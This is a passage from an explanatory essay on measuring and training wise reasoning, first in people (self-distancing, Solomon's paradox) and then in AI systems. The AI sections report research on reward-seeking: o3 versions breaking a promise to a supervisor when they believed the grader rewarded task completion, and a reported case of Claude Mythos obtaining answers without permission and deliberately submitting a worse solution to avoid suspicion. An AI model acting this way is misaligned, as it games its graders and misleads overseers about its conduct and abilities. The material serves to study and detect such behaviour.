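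Brienza and colleagues acknowledge that wise reasoning may be maladaptive in some situations, and suggest using their questionnaire to find out when. To do so, researchers could give people some disputes with two reasonable claims and some with a baseless one, and see whether they seek compromise less when a claim is baseless. If Paul's claim is baseless because he has already sold his share, anyone who agrees that contracts should bind can use the contract to check who answered correctly. If he says he deserves more because he nursed their mother for six years, the researchers would have to decide for themselves whether that gives him a claim.

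## Measuring and training wise reasoning in people

Other parts of wise reasoning besides compromise are also hard to score. Psychologists usually record whether people use the recommended ways of thinking and seldom check whether their decisions improve. Several experiments have raised people's scores, in one case by having them think about themselves in the third person for a minute. How far these results show that wisdom can be trained depends on what the scores measure.

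### Two ways of scoring

In the older method, participants say or write what they think about a dilemma, and raters score their responses. For example, a woman complains to an advice columnist that her husband shows his favourite political news clips to friends who are too polite to refuse. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) describes a wise approach to her problem. She might realise that she doesn't know enough about her husband's motives, consider that his behaviour may be temporary, think about how the friends see it, and look for a way to balance his interests with theirs. An intelligent but self-focused person might instead list every time he had annoyed her.

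In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) had two raters look for five elements of the first approach: intellectual humility, recognition that the world changes, acknowledgement of other people's perspectives, search for a compromise, and consideration of how to resolve the conflict. The raters scored each element from 1 to 5.

| Mark | What the writer did with the theme |
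|---|---|
| 1 | Did not mention it |
| 2 | Mentioned it once, without depth |
| 3 | Mentioned it several times, never in depth |
| 4 | Mentioned it at least once, and developed one mention in depth |
| 5 | Mentioned it several times, and developed two or more mentions in depth |

The raters agreed closely. They hardly ever gave a 3 or a 5, so in practice they were distinguishing between no mention, a passing remark and one developed point.

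As with the letter about the headstone, the raters do not check whether the writer is right. If the wife has very good reason to be sure of her husband's motives and so expresses no doubt, she gets a 1 for humility.

The newer method is the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, a questionnaire by Brienza and colleagues about a recent conflict. Its 21 statements cover five dimensions, and participants rate each statement from 1 to 5.

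| Dimension | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Other people's perspectives | "Put myself in the other person's shoes" |
| Change and different ways the situation could unfold | "Looking for different solutions as the situation evolved" |
| Intellectual humility | "Double-checked whether the other person's opinions might be correct" |
| Compromise and resolution | "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" |
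| An outsider's viewpoint | "Tried to see the conflict from the point of view of an uninvolved person" |

This method's advantage is that it asks about a conflict that really happened. But people may remember themselves as fairer than they were, and no rater sees the reasoning itself. Xu and colleagues collected ratings of how useful each strategy would be. These ratings are even further from behaviour, since someone can sincerely call it useful to consider an opponent's opinion and never do it.

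The dimension about an outsider's viewpoint causes another problem in studies of self-distancing. People who learn to view a quarrel from outside will agree more strongly with the statement about an uninvolved person, so their total score will rise even if nothing else about their reasoning changes. The rating scheme in *Training for Wisdom* avoids this problem because it doesn't score an outsider's viewpoint.

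### One capacity or several

Measures of wisdom agree with each other much less than arithmetic tests do. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* reports that correlations between wisdom measures tend to be no larger than 0.30, so one measure typically accounts for at most about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in another.

Measures of wisdom assess very different things. In the test based on the Berlin model, participants think aloud about problems such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately, and they earn credit for knowledge of life. On the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, people say whether they agree that "My peace of mind is not easily upset". A good social worker could know a great deal about runaway teenagers and have very little peace of mind. Depending on the measure, studies have found that wisdom rises with age, falls, stays level, or peaks or dips in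 midlife. Glück and Weststrate think the measures capture parts of one complex whole, but they also point out that nobody has an external criterion for who is wise, so it is hard to show which measure is best.

Unstable scores also lower the correlations. In *Training for Wisdom*, raters' scores for the same people in two sessions about six weeks apart correlated at 0.48. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites the same figure for the questionnaire over two years. If two tests with this repeatability measured exactly the same capacity and people took them on different days, the tests would correlate at only about 0.48. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then correspond to 0.30 / 0.48, or about 0.63, between the underlying capacities, still well short of the 1.0 expected for a single capacity.

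This correction treats the instability as measurement error, but some of it is probably real variation. Grossmann and Brienza report that one person's wise reasoning varies over several days at least as much as average levels differ between people.

In *Wisdom Reconsidered*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) followed 499 North American adults for a year. Participants repeatedly recalled adverse experiences and rated how much they had shown intellectual humility, recognized uncertainty and change, considered other perspectives and looked for a compromise. The researchers used these ratings to test three common assumptions about wisdom.

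The four features may all reflect one underlying trait, as a fever, a cough and a headache may all come from one infection. Alternatively, they may form a network in which they affect each other directly. For example, a man who admits that he doesn't know why his sister is angry may ask her, and her answer may suggest a compromise. The network model fitted the data better. This matters for training, because an exercise that strengthened a single underlying trait should improve all four features, whereas in a network, improving humility improves the other features only to the extent that it is connected to them.

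The researchers also tested whether people show the features consistently across situations. How relevant people thought the features were, and how much they used them, changed with the situation, and both were less stable over time than personality traits or well-being. This isn't necessarily a fault, since fitting one's approach to the situation is supposed to be one of the skills, but it makes a single test a poor guide to how someone will handle their next problem.

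The last assumption is that differences between people follow the same pattern as changes within one person. But fast typists, for example, often make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Smith and colleagues found that the two patterns differed for wisdom too. So even if humble people compromise more than others, making someone humbler may not make them compromise more.

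Compromise may be the feature least connected with the rest. In *A Heart and A Mind*, Grossmann, Sahdra and Ciarrochi (2016) had raters mark what 150 Australian adults said about political and social issues on four features. A common factor extracted from the four marks correlated at 0.83 with recognising the limits of one's knowledge, 0.71 with considering other perspectives and 0.66 with recognising possible change, but only 0.23 with compromise. This is one study, and compromise may come up less naturally in a discussion of interest rates than in a family quarrel. Still, adding up the four marks can hide that someone is good at noticing uncertainty but poor at reconciling interests, or the reverse.

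### Other people's problems and one's own

King Solomon was famous for judging other people's disputes wisely but managed his own life badly. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, tested whether ordinary people have the same problem. They asked 104 students in romantic relationships to imagine either that their own partner had slept with a close friend or that the same thing had happened to their best friend. The students then rated how important it was to have more information and to search for a compromise, rated how much they had considered the perspectives of the other people involved, and said how many outcomes they could see. Students who imagined the friend's situation scored much higher. Whether the problem was their own or their friend's accounted for 25% of the variation in scores, a large effect for this kind of experiment.

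Some of this gap may be reasonable. A student knows less about her friend's relationship than about her own, so she has more reason to want further information. The other people involved also include the friend, whose perspective she can hardly ignore.

The gap is much smaller when people recall real conflicts and fill in the 21-item questionnaire. Xu and colleagues found average ratings of 3.73 for friends' conflicts and 3.50 for people's own. The difference remained when they left out the dimensions about other people's perspectives and an outsider's viewpoint, so those dimensions do not explain it. But they mention that an earlier study using the same procedure found only a marginal effect.

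Cheng and colleagues ran three studies, mainly on awe, with 1,168 Chinese and American participants in total. The first two compared the two countries.

| Experiment | Kind of conflict | People | Variation explained by whose conflict it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossmann and Kross, first experiment | Imagined infidelity | 104 | 25% |
| Grossmann and Kross, second experiment | Imagined infidelity | 120 | 12% |
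| Xu and colleagues | Recalled conflict | 399 | 3% |
| Cheng and colleagues, first study | Recalled conflict | 469 | 1% |
| Cheng and colleagues, second study | Recalled conflict | 378 | 1% |

The experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why the effect shrinks. Infidelity is more upsetting than most quarrels, and the questions in the 2014 experiments were different.

In the first study by Cheng and colleagues, Americans averaged 3.74 for a friend's conflict and 3.58 for their own, while Chinese participants averaged 3.97 and 3.92. The researchers suggest that a close friend's quarrel may feel almost like one's own in a culture that treats close friends as part of the self. But the difference between the American and Chinese gaps could easily be due to chance. Chinese participants also scored higher overall, which may reflect how people in the two countries use the scale.

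In the third study, half of 321 Chinese adults recalled something like a magnificent landscape, to induce awe, and the other half recalled an ordinary activity. The self-other gap appeared only in the awe group, which averaged 4.16 for friends' conflicts and 3.97 for their own. The other group averaged 4.02 and 4.05. Awe may therefore have helped people think about friends' problems, but it didn't help with their own, which are the ones people reason about less wisely in Solomon's paradox.

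### Practising distance

If people reason better about problems that feel further away, distancing themselves from their own problems might help. Kross and Grossmann (2012), in *Boosting wisdom*, tested this in two experiments, one about career prospects for the unemployed during a recession and the other about what would happen if a participant's preferred candidate lost the 2008 American presidential election. Participants prompted to take a distanced perspective showed more intellectual humility and more "dialecticism", which the University of Michigan's *Cultivating wisdom* (2011) explains as realising that the world is in flux and the future is likely to change.

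Their second experiment with students, published in 2014, used the infidelity story again. For one minute, some of the 120 students thought about the situation using "I" and "me", while others used their own names and third-person pronouns to distance themselves from it. Among students who imagined their own partner's betrayal, distancing raised wise-reasoning scores and accounted for about 6% of the variation. The scores of those who distanced themselves were not detectably different from the scores of students who imagined the friend's situation. With only four groups dividing the sample, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but a third experiment found the same pattern and brought the total to 693 people.

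These comparisons are fairer than the ones between oneself and a friend, because both groups imagined the same betrayal and knew their own relationships equally well. Interpreting the result still requires a value judgement, because some of the questions were about how important it was to search for a compromise and whether a person should generally put the relationship's well-being above their own interests. Distance may have made the students wiser, or more willing to forgive a partner they ought to leave.

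The third experiment also compared people aged 20 to 40 with people aged 60 to 80. The older group reasoned no more wisely about personal conflicts, and distancing helped both groups about equally. If ordinary life reliably corrected how people reason about their relationships, several extra decades would probably make some difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups grew up at different times and answered questions about an imaginary event.

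In *A Heart and A Mind*, however, distancing did not detectably improve wise reasoning. Participants chose an issue that mattered to them, such as school funding or climate change, and thought aloud about how it would develop, using either third-person pronouns or "I" and "me". The researchers suggest that distancing works better for personal problems than for political ones, and better for reflecting on events than for predicting the future. Neither explanation fits the 2012 experiments very well, since those also asked about the future and one of them was about an election. The method may matter more, because the 2012 experiments created distance visually and spatially. The study may also have missed a real effect by chance, since it had 150 participants and the researchers had calculated that they needed 176 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of average size.

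The same experiment provided weak evidence that distancing may work for some people and not others. Higher heart-rate variability (more variation in the time between heartbeats) tends to go with better emotional control. People with higher variability reasoned somewhat more wisely in the distanced group, where the correlation was 0.26, but not in the other group, where it was −0.04. The difference between the correlations was only just statistically significant, so the result needs replicating.

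The experiments so far tested people immediately after a single instruction. *Training for Wisdom* tested whether practice has an effect that outlasts the instruction. In its first trial, 149 people, most of them students, kept a diary for four weeks. Each day they described a social event, preferably an unpleasant one if they had experienced several. Of these people, 77 were randomly assigned to write about themselves in the third person ("Chris thinks...") and 72 to write in the first person. A week before and a week after the diary period, participants came to the laboratory and wrote their thoughts about a recent conflict or irritating encounter. Raters scored these reflections without knowing which instructions each person had received.

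Wise reasoning increased among people who wrote in the third person, relative to those who wrote in the first person. A second trial, which lasted a week, found the same effect. The two trials had 555 participants in total. The second also included a group with no instructions about pronouns, which was a useful comparison because having to write "I" as often as possible might have made the first-person group unusually self-absorbed. The third-person group did better than both of the other groups.

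Participants trained to write in the third person rarely did so by choice. On the one day each week when they could write as they liked, third-person forms made up 16% of their references to themselves, compared with 6% in the first-person group. In the laboratory, nobody used the third person. Grossmann and colleagues think the practice worked by broadening people's view of themselves in a situation, and a shift toward a broader focus statistically accounted for the gain. But the researchers randomly assigned only the pronouns, not the breadth of focus, so something else that changed along with focus might have caused the gain.

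The final test came about a week after the practice ended, and the evidence for longer periods is only observational. Smith and colleagues found that people who reported more self-distancing than usual also reported more wise reasoning three months later. Reporting more distress than usual also predicted more wise reasoning, but social support did not. A painful separation might explain both links, since it could upset someone, make her step back from her life and lead her to think more carefully in the following months. In that case, teaching her to self-distance without the separation might achieve less.

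### What kind of learning this is

The diary instructions told participants which pronouns to use, not whether their thoughts about a quarrel were accurate, so they improved without the kind of correction that teaches forecasters how often they are wrong. Students in the one-minute version could not have learned how relationships develop or what other people want in a minute of saying "she" instead of "I". They must already have been able to think of other perspectives and outcomes, and the instruction got them to do so.

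This helps teachers, because prompting an existing ability is much easier than building a new one. But it is weak evidence of convergence, since people who follow the same instruction will become more alike whether or not they would have learned the same thing from experience.

*Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* makes a broader case for training. Grossmann and Johnson argue that copying admired people also often fails when a problem is ill-defined or a decision will transform someone's life. A grandmother may have handled her marriage very well but still be a poor guide to whether her grandson should move to another country. Metacognitive strategies should help him work out what is different about his situation and adapt. Grossmann and Johnson look to philosophy, psychology and contemplative traditions for ways to teach such strategies, but say that metacognition is "not a cure-all".

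Their reasoning is plausible, but the experiments cover only a small part of it. Participants mostly thought about quarrels, betrayals and political issues, and researchers assessed them within weeks. None followed people through a decision such as emigrating or having a child.

### The laboratory and real life

The psychologist Judith Glück has studied wisdom for more than twenty years and expects that raters would score her answers to a dilemma highly. But she writes in her commentary on the common wisdom model that in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells, slams doors and curses, or at least would like to. She attributes this gap to emotion, which she says the model leaves out. A man who has just discovered his wife's affair has to deal with anger and shame as well as conflicting perspectives, while someone answering questions about an imaginary affair feels much less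 anger or shame.

Other experts also value what she finds missing. She cites a survey in which 30 of them rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how important various characteristics are to wisdom. The average rating was 8.8 for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, 8.3 for empathy and 8.0 for emotional regulation.

Glück and Weststrate later developed the objection into a model in which knowledge, metacognition and self-reflection lead to wise behaviour only if a person also regulates her emotions, cares about others and wants to explore the problem. Someone who reasons well in a calm laboratory may behave badly in a real quarrel because she is too angry to use the skill. A calm and kind person who lacks the reasoning skills will not act wisely either. If this is right, training in metacognition will help some people a lot and others hardly at all, depending on their motives and how well they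 regulate their emotions.

In a 2020 reply to the commentaries, Grossmann and his co-authors clarified what they meant by morality and how it relates to metacognition. The definition in *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* comes closer to answering Glück, because it includes regulating one's emotions. But she had already argued that if perspective-taking and humility include emotional skills, they become very broad and their names no longer fit. The measures also leave out emotion regulation, since the raters' five themes don't include controlling one's temper.

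The diary trials partly address her concern, because participants recalled conflicts from their own lives. But they wrote about them afterwards, alone at a computer and with at least 30 seconds to reflect first, so someone who had behaved badly in a conflict could still write a balanced account of it. Glück noted in 2020 that no research had put people into actual difficult situations to assess their wisdom, and that this would be hard to do ethically. Researchers could, however, ask both people in a real quarrel what each of them did, or observe couples discussing something they already disagree about.

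### Scores and later outcomes

Some evidence does connect wise reasoning with behaviour, not just with what people might write to sound wise. HealthDay's *Psychological Distancing May Be Key to Wisdom* reports that in the 2012 election experiment, people who took a distanced perspective also became more cooperative and less polarised, and some chose to join a bipartisan discussion group. Because the researchers assigned the perspective, distancing rather than personality probably produced the difference. But the researchers chose to treat joining as a good result, and someone who believes that the other party threatens democracy might think it wiser to spend the evening campaigning.

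The longer-term evidence is observational. Grossmann and Brienza describe American data in which people who were intellectually humble, recognised change and considered different perspectives later reported increases in positive emotions and life satisfaction over 20 years. This is better evidence than measuring wisdom and happiness on the same day, because the reasoning came first. However, good health or a secure job could make people both more open-minded at the start and happier later.

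Such long-term data are unusual. *Wisdom in time*, a systematic review, finds that many conclusions about how wisdom develops or what it leads to rest on studies that measured everything at a single point in time. Grossmann's example, in his encyclopedia entry, is the claim that wisdom leads to well-being. He also criticises the field's reliance on questionnaires that ignore context, because they don't assess whether a strategy such as humility suits the situation.

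Well-being may not be the right outcome to measure anyway. Glück describes research on how people look back on difficult experiences. Some look for a happy ending that lets them put the experience behind them, and this kind of reflection was associated with well-being. Others try to understand what happened and how they contributed to it, which can hurt but was associated with wisdom. A teacher who used her pupils' happiness as her only feedback might therefore train them to tell themselves comforting stories.

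Glück and Weststrate would not judge a single act by its outcome. They argue that behaviour can be wise even if it ends badly, just as aggressive behaviour is still aggressive if it harms nobody. This is reasonable, because some situations have no good solution and luck affects the rest. But they also expect wise behaviour to make a good outcome more likely, and researchers can test that with enough cases. Suppose training raised the share of conflicts that people resolve within three months from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 390 people in each group, several times as many as kept the four-week diary. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as resolving a conflict. For example, some people would not call a quarrel resolved if a daughter stopped arguing with her father because she had given up on him.

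Forecasts would avoid some of this difficulty. At present, someone who lists four ways in which a conflict might unfold scores higher than someone who lists one, even if that one is what happens. Participants could instead estimate, before and after training, the probability that they and the other person will be speaking in a month, that the other person will apologise, or that the same argument will recur. The researchers could later calculate Brier scores to see whether thinking of more possibilities made people's expectations more accurate.

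## Training wise reasoning in AI systems

The diary exercises and the minute of third-person thinking got people to use abilities they already had. AI developers can go further, because they can score a model's answers and adjust the model itself after each batch, thousands of times. If they score the answers for wise reasoning, the model will learn to produce whatever scores highly, which may not be the skill they wanted.

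### Scoring the strategy as well as the answer

Training usually scores a model's outputs, so it affects the reasoning behind them only indirectly. Johnson and colleagues accept that this may favour good reasoning, since good reasoning tends to produce good answers. But developers often can't tell which strategies a model is using, and an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Such a model could often imitate a wise person's decisions without being metacognitively wise.

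They suggest two ways around this. In two-step training, the model first learns to recognise when a strategy such as humility applies, and then learns to carry it out. Alternatively, the model outputs both its strategy and its answer for each test case, and is rewarded only if the combination is correct.

The earlier diagnosis example shows what rewarding the combination would change. In unfamiliar cases, the doctor was right 40% of the time on her own and 65% of the time when she consulted a colleague. Suppose a model is in her position, a reward is worth 1 point, and the developer has decided that consulting is the right strategy.

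| What the model does in unfamiliar cases | Average reward for the diagnosis alone | Average reward for the right combination |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on its own judgement | 0.40 | 0 |
| Consults | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Rewarding the diagnosis alone favours consulting by only 0.25 points, because the model still gets a reward for every lucky guess. Rewarding the combination increases the difference to 0.65 points, so the model should learn to consult sooner.

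But the developer needs an answer key for strategies as well as for diagnoses. Here he can calculate the right strategy from the success rates once he has decided how much to penalize a consultation. Nobody can calculate the right strategy for a family quarrel this way. Johnson and colleagues propose comparing the model with what a wise human would do, or judging how acceptable its explanation is.

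A developer who uses a wise human as the standard has to choose that person, and measures of wisdom agree so poorly that two developers could choose very different people. This standard would also penalize a model for finding a better solution than the chosen human's. Johnson and colleagues themselves ask how people would know if AI wisdom exceeded human wisdom.

Judging models by their explanations rewards persuasiveness. Johnson and colleagues cite research suggesting that models make up explanations that do not match their underlying reasoning. This also weakens the case for rewarding the combination. A developer can observe whether a model consulted someone, but a model that reports having considered the limits of its knowledge may only have written that it did.

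### One training step

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model wise reasoning using the letter about the headstone, which Dawn ordered without asking her two brothers. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same letter and a grader scores each one. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

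The developer borrows the five themes and the five-point scale that Grossmann's raters used for people. The example below uses four invented answers to show how the step might go.

| Answer | Average mark | Difference from the group's average of 2.1 | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask Dawn whether she thought her brothers had agreed to pay" | 1.4 | −0.7 | Less likely |
| "Refuse to pay, since she never asked" | 1.0 | −1.1 | Less likely |
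| A passing remark on each of the five themes | 2.0 | −0.1 | Slightly less likely |
| A developed point on each theme, ending with a proposal to pay a third each | 4.0 | +1.9 | More likely |

The advice to ask Dawn may be the most useful of the four. In the experiment with couples, asking a partner for their point of view worked far better than imagining it. But the advice touches on only two themes, without depth, so training makes the model less likely to give it.

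For a mathematics problem, only the scoring would differ, because a program could compare each answer with the known solution. The headstone example uses rater feedback instead of this outcome feedback. The update uses only the scores, so it works the same way whether they come from a correct solution or a rater's taste.

The developer could keep some outcome feedback by also scoring the model's forecasts, such as the probability that Dawn would accept a third from each brother, against how real families respond to similar offers. This would be slow because training needs many thousands of answers, and it would correct only the model's beliefs about how people react.

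### How a model could learn to sound humble

Because expressing doubt never lowers a mark on this scale, the model does best by expressing doubt in every answer, even if the letter includes a signed note in which Dawn promises to pay for the headstone herself. Rewards for calibration avoid this problem because they penalise unnecessary doubt. A model could also learn to always recommend compromise, since the scale credits compromise even when one side's claim is baseless.

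A model could also pick up humble language even if no rater rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. The researchers gave some actions a trait correlated with quality that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

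A simple calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose half of a model's answers contain the phrase "I may be wrong". The raters ignore the phrase, but those answers happen to be better argued and average 4 points, compared with 3 for the rest. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the change in the phrase's frequency *T*:

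Δ*T* = Cov(*T*, *R*) / *R̄*

Here *R̄* is the average score, 3.5. The covariance of the phrase with the score *R* is 0.5 × 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.25, so the phrase's frequency rises by 0.25 / 3.5, or about 7 percentage points, to 57%. If the difference in scores stays the same, 95% of answers contain the phrase after ten rounds. A phrase that starts in 1% of answers reaches about 15% after ten rounds.

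As the phrase "I may be wrong" spreads to poorly argued answers, its covariance with quality may fall to zero. Training then no longer encourages the phrase, but doesn't remove it either. The phrase would appear in almost every answer, so users couldn't use it to judge when to doubt the model.

Real training changes many habits at once, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show that a developer can't infer from a model's humble language that training rewarded humility, or that the model is humble.

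### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn about the grader itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that tries to please the grader then behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want.

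The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite false beliefs by training each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader, both are following the grader rather than the users.

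The documents had to describe both the grader's preference and the users' preference. A model that learned only that the grader likes single quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to be helpful.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any documents they read. The increase was clear on two of the four main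 tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. The documents said that the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one favoring honesty and the other favoring completion of the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
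|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9% in the copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty, so someone who tested only those copies would conclude that training had made the model more honest. A test of wise reasoning could mislead developers in the same way. A model that has learned that graders reward humility may become humbler on the test but less humble wherever it expects the grader to reward something else.

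Pleasing a grader can require some of the skills that developers want to teach, such as working out what someone else wants and noticing which situations call for different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so it deliberately submitted a worse solution.

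The effect is not universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied, or the method may work less well on that model. Højmark and colleagues also found large differences between two models trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. All these experiments were about coding, so the same numbers may not apply to personal advice.

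### Why varied training may not help

Developers often vary the training tasks so that a model learns a general skill instead of a separate trick for each task. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that this variety also makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 practice answers. If they all concern one kind of problem, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds, each trick can earn a reward at most ten times, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn a reward on every answer.

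Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test the so far mostly qualitative arguments about how training changes a model's traits.

Varied training problems should favour real metacognitive skill as well as reward-seeking, because both work on many kinds of problem. To favour the skill over reward-seeking, training must include cases where the two earn different scores. Factual questions can provide such cases if the grader knows the answers, because a model that guesses what the grader would like to hear will sometimes be wrong. For the headstone letter, the grader's opinion is the score, so a model that predicts this opinion perfectly will always score at least as high as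 a wise one, even if training includes many more family quarrels.

Developers could at least check for the problem by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders like expressions of doubt and users want definite answers, and another on documents with those preferences reversed. If the copies differ greatly in how much doubt they express about the same questions, much of their humility depends on what they think the grader wants.

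### Testing AI systems for wisdom

Training also needs an independent test of whether it has worked. Johnson and colleagues think such a test should describe each situation in enough detail to resemble real life and judge the reasoning as well as the result. They note that existing tests of AI metacognition have focused on calibration, which is much easier to measure but does not capture the richness of everyday problems.

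Johnson and colleagues would start with the dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. The published versions are probably in the models' training data, so researchers would have to write new ones. Human raters would score the answers against criteria set in advance, or other models would do so if the models' scores agreed with each other. Johnson and colleagues would also include problems that AI systems might face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

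The paper proposes this test but reports no scores from it and no figures for agreement among raters. Related work measures narrower or different abilities. For example, *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates only one of the skills, humility, in AI agents that face conflicting knowledge.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gives models questionnaires and reasoning tasks designed for people, and converts the results to a scale from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational). One of its tasks shows how a fixed standard can conflict with perspective-taking. In a common version of the "beauty contest" game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all pick 0. Real players usually don't. If their average is 36, the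 winning number is 24. The test scores answers higher the closer they are to the theoretical solution, so a model that correctly predicted its opponents and picked 24 would score worse than one that picked 0 and lost.

Using models as raters would make large tests much cheaper, but a model whose ratings match people's on one set of answers may not match them on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examined a model that rated the psychological depth of stories and had agreed well with people on the stories used to select it. When given closely matched pairs of stories by leading models, one written with extra reasoning and one without, the rater almost always chose the story written with reasoning. Human readers chose that story about half the time, and their preferences depended on which family of models had written the stories.

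A developer who used this rater for training would push the model toward a quality that readers did not consistently prefer. The same could happen with wisdom, especially as models improve and the differences between their answers become subtler. New human ratings would reveal where the rater and readers disagree, but they would still only measure how people judge the answers.

Johnson and colleagues consider advance testing a crucial start but no substitute for real-world experience, so they want society to integrate such systems slowly. Slow integration would give people time to notice bad advice whose consequences are visible, but it would not settle disputes about what good advice would have been.

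### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

Recent evidence about AI progress may seem to conflict. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. But the evaluation organisation METR finds in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

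A model can improve at both checkable and open-ended tasks while the gap between them grows. If its score rises from 50 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 30 to 45 on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 20 points to 45. Training with reliable automatic scores would help explain such a pattern, since developers can run it at much greater scale than training that depends on human judgement. Some of what models learn from checkable tasks, such as noticing a contradiction, should also help with open-ended ones.

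The reason a task is hard to score matters for wise reasoning. A research plan is hard to score because someone may have to spend months carrying it out, but a bad plan will eventually fail, and experts with different values can often agree on its faults before then. The headstone dispute would be hard to score even if everyone could see ten years into the future, because the family would still disagree about what Dawn's brothers owed her. METR's findings concern abilities relevant to AI research and development, so they are encouraging for tasks like the research plan. They are much weaker evidence about whether training can teach a model to weigh people's interests.

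Scores on open-ended tasks also depend partly on raters. If a model has learned what raters like, its scores will rise faster than the quality of its work. The real improvement may therefore be smaller than the rise in scores, though this doesn't mean there has been none.

### Whether training is enough

Johnson and colleagues also raise the possibility that current models cannot reach human-level metacognition no matter how much training they get, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk". Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far without explicitly planning ahead. While the model computes a token, information passes through its layers from first to last, and the later layers send nothing back to the earlier ones. Metacognition requires reflecting on one's thoughts and devising ways to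 regulate them, which may be difficult for such a system.

The models of late 2026 make the strong form of this doubt hard to defend. METR estimates that public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It is hard to see how they could do this without planning and noticing when an approach has failed. Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so a model can reread a mistaken step and correct it, even though no information flows backward within a single pass.

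Training alone has also improved some metacognitive skills. The small model rewarded for calibration became much better at stating its confidence without any change to its architecture. In the experiments on grader-pleasing, versions of o3 showed a worrying form of monitoring when they considered what kind of test they might be in, found evidence against their first guess and changed their plans.

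Architecture may still matter. Companies do not publish the full designs of their leading models, and some of the improvement may come from software around the model that stores notes or runs checks. Leading models also still differ widely in how often they guess when they lack an answer. But for conflicts of interest, the lack of independent feedback now looks like a greater obstacle than generating text one token at a time.

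Johnson and colleagues list several design changes to AI systems that might help. One is a set of checkpoints at which the system assesses its own confidence. If confidence falls below a threshold, the system pauses and either tries again or seeks outside verification. Developers would set the threshold using cases with known answers, so the method would suit factual questions best.

A system could also record how reliable each source of information has been and update the record as errors appear. Suppose it starts by treating every possible accuracy rate for a medical website as equally likely. If eight of the first ten claims it checks are right, a standard Bayesian calculation puts the chance that the next claim is right at (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%. If only two were right, the chance would be 25%. Systems with different aims would reach the same figures from the same record, which makes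 this method a good candidate for convergence. It works only for claims that someone can check, which excludes an advice columnist's views on family duty.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest having independently trained systems debate or cross-examine an answer before it becomes final. A second system might point out that the first ignored the signed note from Dawn. This check is useful only if the systems make different mistakes. If their developers trained them with the same raters, both may favor the same superficially balanced answer, and their agreement would add little. If the systems disagree about what is fair, someone still has to choose between their answers.

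### Wisdom in the use of machines

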